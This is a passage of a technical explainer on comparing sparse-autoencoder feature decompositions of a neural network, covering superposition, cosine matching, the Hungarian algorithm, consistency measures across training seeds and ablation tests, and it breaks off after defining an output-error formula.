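# Translating between feature decompositions of one neural network: matching, stitching, meta-dictionaries and ensembles

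## What a decomposition is and how two of them can differ

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this research relies on feature decompositions, which rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few learned parts. Each part should ideally stand for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a famous name. Two training runs of the same method on the same network often return different parts, and so do runs that differ in size or training data. Researchers have built methods for translating one decomposition into another, and their results bear on a question philosophers of science have long asked about theories, which is whether two descriptions that look different disagree about anything.

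A network processes its input in layers. For each position in the input (in a language model, a word or part of a word), a layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Each entry in this vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the entries one at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

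A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little. The overlap makes the presence of one feature look like the faint presence of several others, but this does little harm when most features are absent most of the time. In one demonstration, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features. It stored only the two most important when the features were common, but more than two when they were rare. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

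### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, then an activation $x$ should be roughly a weighted sum of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is a direction, and the number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. With more directions than $x$ has entries, the equation has endlessly many solutions. The problem is manageable only if we also require almost all the $f_i(x)$ to be zero. Even then, an exact search is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

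A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximation to that search. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because of its weakness: a stronger method might dig out features that the network itself has no means of reading. An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activations. Each entry of that hidden layer is a latent, and latent $i$ has two learned vectors, an encoder row $e_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. In the basic version the SAE computes

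$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + \beta_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder row sets how strongly the latent responds to $x$, the bias $\beta_i$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The resulting nonnegative number $f_i(x)$ is the latent's code. The decoder multiplies each direction by its code and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents, $m$, is its width. "Feature" is best kept for what a latent is supposed to capture, since a latent may capture nothing.

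Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left term measures reconstruction error. The right term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the codes and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest codes and sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction alone. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids a side effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every code, including those that ought to be large.

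These dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Even that SAE lost a good deal of the information in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Two decompositions can therefore differ in what they leave out as well as in how they describe the rest.

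### Six latents or nine

Suppose a network's activations encode one coloured shape at a time: a circle, square or triangle that is red, green or blue. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE has nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. The coloured shapes come from a 1989 discussion of neural codes by Thorpe. Olah (2023) used them in *Distributed Representations*, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) turned them into an example with two SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

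Training can favour the nine-latent dictionary over the six-latent one. Suppose the network uses six perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the blue and square directions. Both dictionaries can reconstruct this activation perfectly, but their L1 penalties differ. The six-latent dictionary uses two codes of 1, for a penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses a single "blue square" direction, which has length 1 and lies halfway between blue and square, so its code and its penalty are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Under TopK the result depends on $k$. With $k = 1$ the six-latent dictionary has to drop either the colour or the shape and loses half the squared length of the activation, while the nine-latent one loses nothing. With $k = 2$ both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their losses are equal. The encoder can detect the combination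 with a "blue square" row that responds equally to blue and to square, and a negative bias that cancels the response to either one alone.

The nine-latent dictionary needs three more latents, but the loss does not penalize width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly, with no structure worth studying. A lower loss is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found better features.

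Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, made this argument early and added that an SAE may miss a rare feature as a result. If two other features are common and often occur together, an SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature and one for their combination, leaving none for the rare feature. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, tested a small version of the coloured shapes, with two sets of two features stored in two dimensions. Their SAEs mostly learned the combinations. Changing the learning rate or the penalty weight did not reliably prevent this, and the tendency largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples contained only a single feature. The set-up somewhat favours combinations, because two sets of two give four features and also four combinations, so representing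 the combinations needs no extra width. With larger sets each combination becomes rare, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the separate features instead.

### Which differences count

Two dictionaries can differ without computing different functions. Latents have no inherent order, so shuffling an SAE's encoder rows and decoder directions in the same way leaves its function unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, accordingly treat a shuffled copy as having the same features. They also mention a scale symmetry in ReLU networks. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. Training could therefore defeat the L1 penalty by making every code tiny and lengthening the decoder directions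 to compensate, so the standard recipe fixes every direction at length 1. TopK SAEs generally lack this scale symmetry, because scaling up one latent's codes can push other latents out of the top $k$.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give a formal test of sameness. Take two SAEs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and decoder matrices $D$ and $D'$. They are nearly the same if some reordering $\Pi$ of the latents makes both of these differences small:

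$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

They also let $\Pi$ flip signs, because their SAEs permit negative codes. The test requires agreement in codes as well as directions because two decompositions can share the same directions but differ in their codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately from the same directions but activates different latents on some inputs.

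The nine-latent dictionary shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation encodes a red circle and a blue square as the sum of the red, circle, blue and square directions. The "red circle" and "blue square" latents reconstruct that sum, and so do "red square" and "blue circle", with equal coefficients and equal accuracy. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique if the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, exceeds $2k$. Here the spark is 4, so the condition guarantees a unique code with one active latent but not with two.

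The three remaining kinds of difference, in directions, codes and width, may be meaningful. The usual measure for directions is the decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the coloured-shape example, the decoder cosine is 0.71 between "blue" and "blue square", 0.5 between "blue square" and "blue circle", and 0 between "blue" and "red".

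Several choices made before training affect the resulting decomposition. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, replaces many latents. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unstable latents individually contribute little. Width matters because a broad latent in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The activation function also matters because ReLU with an L1 penalty and TopK impose sparsity in different ways.

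The choice of sparsity level also affects which features an SAE learns. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too few active latents per input mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and one with too many also mixes features. The paper estimates that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. If so, some of the disagreement between published dictionaries comes from an incorrect sparsity setting and could be fixed.

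To measure the effect of training data, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five collections of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the SAE directions had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variance, matched at most 15% of its directions and typically about 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the SAE overlap. Still, in some pairs of collections, most SAE directions had no counterpart.

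### Canonical units

Many researchers hoped that a good enough SAE would find the one definitive set of features in a network. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variant sets), complete (it includes every feature that is needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The coloured shapes already show a problem with this idea. Both dictionaries cover every input, so completeness cannot decide between them. Atomicity favours the six-feature dictionary, since "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square", but the training loss often favours the nine-feature one. From experiments on two language models, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width is likely to yield canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

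Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a well-behaved dictionary of $M$ "atoms", and that the inputs are rich enough to produce every combination of $K$ atoms with freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and that a dictionary of fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ active ones. Any other exact dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ is the same dictionary in a different order. They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and needs another word for "no sidewalk" to describe it.

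The nine-latent dictionary needs only one active latent where the six-latent one needs two, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the inputs do not meet the richness condition. No input is both red and blue, and colour and shape always appear at the same relative strength. If the strengths varied, so that a faint blue could appear with a sharply drawn square, a single latent out of the nine would no longer rebuild the activation exactly. Whether real networks meet the richness condition is an empirical question, and even if they do, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the atoms. In the toy experiments of Anders and colleagues, the SAEs settled on pairs more cleanly when the strengths varied independently. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of codes, whereas the theorem counts active latents in exact descriptions, and minimising one does not always minimise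 the other.

Whether or not canonical units exist, researchers need some way to relate two dictionaries of the same network, and four methods are in use. Matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other. Stitching adds latents from one dictionary to another, or swaps them in, and measures how the reconstruction changes. A meta-dictionary is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, and could, for example, break a "blue square" latent into "blue" and "square". An ensemble uses several dictionaries together as one.

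## Matching latents one to one across training runs

Matching latents one to one is the most direct way to translate between two dictionaries, although some latents have no good counterpart. Researchers mostly apply it to SAEs that differ only in their seed, so that any disagreement must come from the seed.

### From a table of cosines to a pairing

The procedure starts with the decoder cosine between every latent in the first dictionary and every latent in the second. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents that makes about a billion cosines. The next steps are easier to follow with two dictionaries, A and B, of three latents each:

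| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B, the latent with the highest cosine. This pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The mean maximum cosine is the average of these three cosines, 0.75. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and a co-author, the first public report on interpreting networks with SAEs.

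This rule allows two latents to have the same partner, and its result depends on which dictionary we start from. In the table, B2 is not the nearest neighbour of any latent. If we start from B instead, the three highest cosines are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, and the average falls to 0.65.

A one-to-one matching uses every latent exactly once. Two dictionaries of three latents each allow six pairings, but the number grows as a factorial, so trying them all is infeasible for real dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the highest total cosine in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary width. It relies on the fact that every pairing uses each column of the cosine matrix once, so subtracting a constant from a whole column lowers every total equally and preserves their ranking.

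In the table, A1 and A2 both have their highest cosine with B1. Subtracting 0.30 from column B1 changes A1's row to 0.65, 0.30 and 0.10, A2's to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, and A3's to −0.20, 0.25 and 0.40. A2's highest value is now shared by B1 and B2, so pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives every row its maximum. No other pairing can have a higher total, so this one is the best. Its average cosine in the original table is 0.65.

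The last step is to apply a threshold. If a latent needs a cosine of at least 0.7 to count as shared, two of A's three latents are shared under the nearest-neighbour rule but only one is under the one-to-one rule. The Hungarian algorithm maximises the total cosine, which doesn't always maximise the number of pairs above the threshold. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.72 and 0.69 with two candidates, and another has 0.69 and 0.20 with the same two. The algorithm chooses the two pairs with cosines of 0.69, so neither latent counts as shared, although the other assignment includes a pair at 0.72.

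Nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching rarely give different results on real dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose found that the great majority of latents get the same cosine similarity under both rules. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbours to Hungarian matching, 97.8% of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both. The choice of rule therefore explains little of the disagreement between published results.

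### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on trained SAEs by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

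A cosine threshold of 0.7 is still a lenient standard for calling two latents the same. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and each can reproduce just under half of the other's squared length. The "blue" and "blue square" latents, with a cosine of 0.71, would pass, and so would their encoder rows, even though only "blue" is active on blue circles. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, points out more generally that matched latents can add the same direction to an activation while responding to different parts of an image.

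This doesn't seem to be the usual case across seeds. Lim and colleagues compared the codes of matched latents on 1.31 million tokens (the words and word parts that a language model reads) and found a median correlation of 0.90. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. But they checked only latents with a match in every run, so this result does not cover the doubtful cases.

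The exact threshold matters more when many pairs lie near it. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosine similarities of matched pairs form two clusters, one high and one low. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the share of stable latents for every type of SAE but doesn't change how the types rank. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

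Cosines can also be high for a reason unrelated to features. If a network's activations have a large mean, vectors near the data all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Brzozowski and Chung clustered the activations of the language model Pythia 160M and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation.

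### How much survives a change of seed

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule than a decoder threshold. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, and called it an orphan otherwise. They applied the rule to two TopK SAEs of width 32,768, both trained on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

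Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The two cases differ in model, width and training text, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and matched all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. As runs are added, a curve that levels off above zero also fits the share of latents found in only one run better than a curve that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain without a counterpart however many runs one added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

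Many orphans are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a larger language model write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples, then use that explanation to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recur in more runs score higher on average, but many orphans also score well. One orphan, whose explanation scored 0.865, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The other run's SAE has no latent for those country names, and the latent matched to this orphan, at a similarity of 0.10, responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

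The latents that fire most often tend to appear in all nine runs, and those that fire least often tend to be orphans, which appear in only one. However, a significant number of orphans fire more often than the average latent found in all nine runs.

In the Pythia experiments, wider dictionaries and dictionaries with more active latents per input shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training raised the fraction. Paulo and Belrose concluded in their 2025 preprint that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of latents that almost never recur from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. The effect of width therefore seems to depend on the model and the layer.

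Sparsity has a more consistent effect, and it can be drastic. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs of width 8,192 on Pythia 70M at each of three sparsity levels. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents per input, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Dead latents, which rarely or never fire, explain part of the drop at 256, where only 21% of latents fired often enough to measure. But even among those, only about 16% were stable.

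### Reappearance across 96 runs

Comparing two runs gives a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a probability, so they trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. For each latent in one of them, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If that number is $X_i$ for latent $i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

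$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The SAEs were TopK, with 16,384 latents and 64 active per input, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 1 billion tokens. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Paulo and Belrose's nine runs had implied this unevenness.

An average reappearance probability is also the expected share of latents matched in one new run, so 0.75 is the same kind of number as the 42% for Pythia, though much higher. The two experiments differ in model, width and the part of the network they decompose. Gerasimov and colleagues also ignore the encoder rows, which makes a match easier to get. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

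To compare types of SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its reappearance probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. All the SAEs in their comparison had the same width and decomposed the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active latents per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
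| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they explain less variance, reaching 0.833 with about 60 active latents, compared with 0.892 for TopK with 64. JumpReLU matches the best TopK explained variance, 0.902, with a third as many unstable latents, but it uses 93 active latents per input instead of 80.

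Longer training does not eliminate unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data of their main TopK SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then flattened near 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but increasingly slowly.

To test whether SAEs would agree with each other even if the network had learned nothing, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed and unstable latents dominated, so recurrence does depend on what the network has learned. However, latents from the random network could still get high scores for their automatic explanations, so a good explanation does not show that a latent reflects anything the network learned. This weakens the case for orphans that rests on their explanations alone.

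Unstable latents also have less effect than stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still changed explained variance only slightly and made GPT-2's next-word predictions modestly worse, whereas removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. The explanations of the two groups also differ. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. OpenAI's GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy. Although unstable latents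 have little effect individually, they are not pure noise, because together they span a subspace that recurs across seeds.

Few researchers have the compute for 96 runs, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single run which of its latents would recur. They trained a simple classifier on six statistics of each latent, such as how often it fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by firing frequency alone.

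The most useful single statistic was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every seed would have to find an isolated direction but that different seeds could learn different directions in a crowded region. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance at first, but reached 77% after they rescaled the statistics to that model.

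### Is consistency attainable?

Paulo and Belrose took their results to mean that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations rather than a list of the features a network really uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued instead, in *Position*, that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs and that high consistency is achievable.

Song and colleagues' case for prioritizing consistency is largely practical. Interpreting latents takes a lot of work, and the labels are of little use to the next researcher if a new run produces different latents. Outsiders who cannot inspect an SAE's training data have more reason to trust a latent that recurs across runs. Song and colleagues also argue that consistency matters even to researchers who care more about larger circuits than individual latents, because any circuit described in terms of latents changes when the latents do.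 In the published version of the paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Song, Muhamed and colleagues make the more modest request that researchers report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of width $m$ with directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, it is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

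$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as the same. PW-MCC is 0.65 for the three-latent dictionaries A and B. Song and colleagues measured about 0.80 for TopK SAEs of width 16,384 trained on Pythia 160M with 500 million tokens.

Their theoretical argument is a uniqueness theorem. Suppose two TopK SAEs with $m$ latents each reconstruct the data perfectly, and different codes with $k$ active latents always give different activations. Then the two dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale, provided the data include a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples. For 16,384 latents, that is about $10^{24}$ examples even if only three latents are active at a time. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which no SAE on a language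 model achieves. It shows that large dictionaries can in principle be unique, but it cannot explain the figure of 0.80.

Experiments on artificial data are more informative because the true directions are known. With 16 true directions and 16 latents, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. With 80 true directions and 160 latents, the recovery score was still 0.95, but PW-MCC between two runs was only 0.77. The recovery score counts only the 80 latents that best match the true directions, while PW-MCC pairs all 160. Surplus latents can therefore lower PW-MCC even when both dictionaries have found every true direction.

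Runs can also agree on latents that are not atomic. If every run found the nine coloured-shape latents, PW-MCC would be 1, even though "blue square" combines a colour and a shape. High consistency shows that the data and the training method together determine the result, but not that the method has found the smallest parts.

### How 0.80 and 30% can both be true

The PW-MCC of 0.80 and the 30% of shared latents on Llama differ partly because the first is an average and the second is a share above a threshold. A pair with a cosine of 0.65 counts as 0.65 in the average but doesn't count toward the share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The mean matched decoder cosine was 0.454, and the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same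 partner for 66.6% of the latents, but only 2.2% passed Paulo and Belrose's full test.

The choice of statistic cannot be the whole explanation, however. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7. Their cosines are at most 1 and the others are below 0.7, so the mean is at most $s + 0.7(1 - s)$. A mean of 0.80 therefore requires $s$ to be at least one third. The same two dictionaries could not have a mean of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 30% if only decoder cosines counted. The encoder condition could lower the shared fraction, although Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated.

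The more important reason is that the two numbers describe different dictionaries. Song and colleagues used a model with a fiftieth of the parameters and an SAE with an eighth of the width, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models and narrower dictionaries. The 30% also came from a standard training recipe, while Song and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the ones with the highest PW-MCC. In their data, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.58, so the shared fraction was probably high as well.

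Even in the tuned SAEs, consistency depended on how often a latent fired. Matched pairs that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.96. The rarest pairs, which fired at most 2.4 times per million, averaged 0.51, so the overall average is a poor guide to the consistency of rare features.

Studies still disagree on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more consistent, but Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose, in the public review of their paper, suggested dead latents as part of the explanation. There is no reason for a dead latent to end up near any particular direction, so a dictionary with many of them scores badly even if its other latents are consistent. This fits the data of Song and colleagues, in which a large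 group of rarely active latents lowered the average for the ReLU SAEs. It will remain unclear which type is more consistent until someone compares them at equal numbers of live latents.

### Training for agreement

Starting two runs from the same initial weights is the easiest way to make them agree, and this has misled researchers more than once. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. They concluded that an earlier success in matching latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed.

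Archetypal SAEs require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of points taken from the data, and their designers reported more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung found that all the runs had started from identical decoder directions. On Pythia 160M, archetypal SAEs with this shared start had a mean matched cosine of 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 of ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts. Ordinary SAEs given the same fixed start reached 0.89 and also reconstructed better. When both types had random starts, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly, with a mean maximum cosine of about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, against 0.83 for ordinary TopK. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points, and only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

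Other changes to training do seem to help runs with different seeds converge. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, looked at the inner product of each latent's encoder row $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. If an activation is exactly $c\,d_i$ and only latent $i$ is active, perfect reconstruction without biases requires a code of $c$, and therefore $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In ordinary SAEs many latents come close to this, but a substantial group have values near zero, and those tend to be hard to interpret. Aligned training forces the value to be 1 by computing the encoder row from a freely trained vector $a_i$:

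$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\, d_i$$

In tests on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this raised the mean maximum cosine similarity across seeds. It also improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents, which had made up about 20% of small ReLU dictionaries. Having fewer dead latents should itself raise the mean, which may explain part of the gain in stability.

Weight regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, gives a more ambiguous result. Jedryszek and Crook applied it to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). The share of live latents that passed the full encoder and decoder test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per input, the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at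 most about 330 to roughly 600.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable width, and that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents might do as well, but they did not train one. Their unregularised SAEs are also an unusually weak baseline. Fewer than 10% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues got 64% stable latents from the same layer of the same model, with half the width and somewhat less sparse codes. Regularisation did improve steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% among latents for which the automatic pipeline produced a valid explanation.

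More training data also makes dictionaries agree more closely. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of inputs, and the share of latents that passed the full test rose from 2% to 17%, then 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41%, then 47%.

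Reconstruction, by contrast, was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. Scores for automatic explanations did not rise steadily with more data, and in several cases they fell. Two SAEs can therefore do equally well on standard tests even when most of their latents don't match.

The SAEs in this experiment may have shared a random seed. Two of three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they did share a seed, dictionaries trained from different seeds would probably agree even less.

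The printed examples also show that matched latents can respond to very different text when the cosines are low. In one pair, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the encoder and decoder matchings give the same partner. Yet the latent from the small run responds to medical words, especially about cancer, and its partner in the reference responds to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

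## Testing whether matched latents behave alike

Matched latents can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different inputs. Suppose one dictionary has a latent that adds the "blue" direction on blue circles, and another has a latent that adds the same direction on blue squares. Their decoder cosine is 1, but they are never active together. Removing the first changes how the network processes blue circles, and removing the second how it processes blue squares.

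Whether matched latents behave alike matters to anyone who edits a network by removing a latent and expects the same edit to work with a dictionary from another training run. Researchers can check a match by removing each latent separately and comparing the effects, or by comparing the inputs on which the two latents fire.

### Removing a latent and its match

Li compares effects with what he calls the output test. He applies it to two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are networks that turn an image into vectors for other programs to use. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. The SAEs decompose the activations of one layer, called the edited layer. The test has four steps:

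1. Run the encoder on a set of images and record its output, meaning all the vectors from its last layer.
2. Ablate a latent of the first SAE. On every patch, multiply the latent's code by its decoder direction, subtract the result from the activation at the edited layer, and run the later layers on what remains. The change in the output is the effect $\delta$.
3. Find the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed, using the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions. Ablate the match from the original activations in the same way, with the second SAE computing its own codes. The change in the output is the effect $\delta'$.
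4. Compare the two effects over all the images with the output error:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

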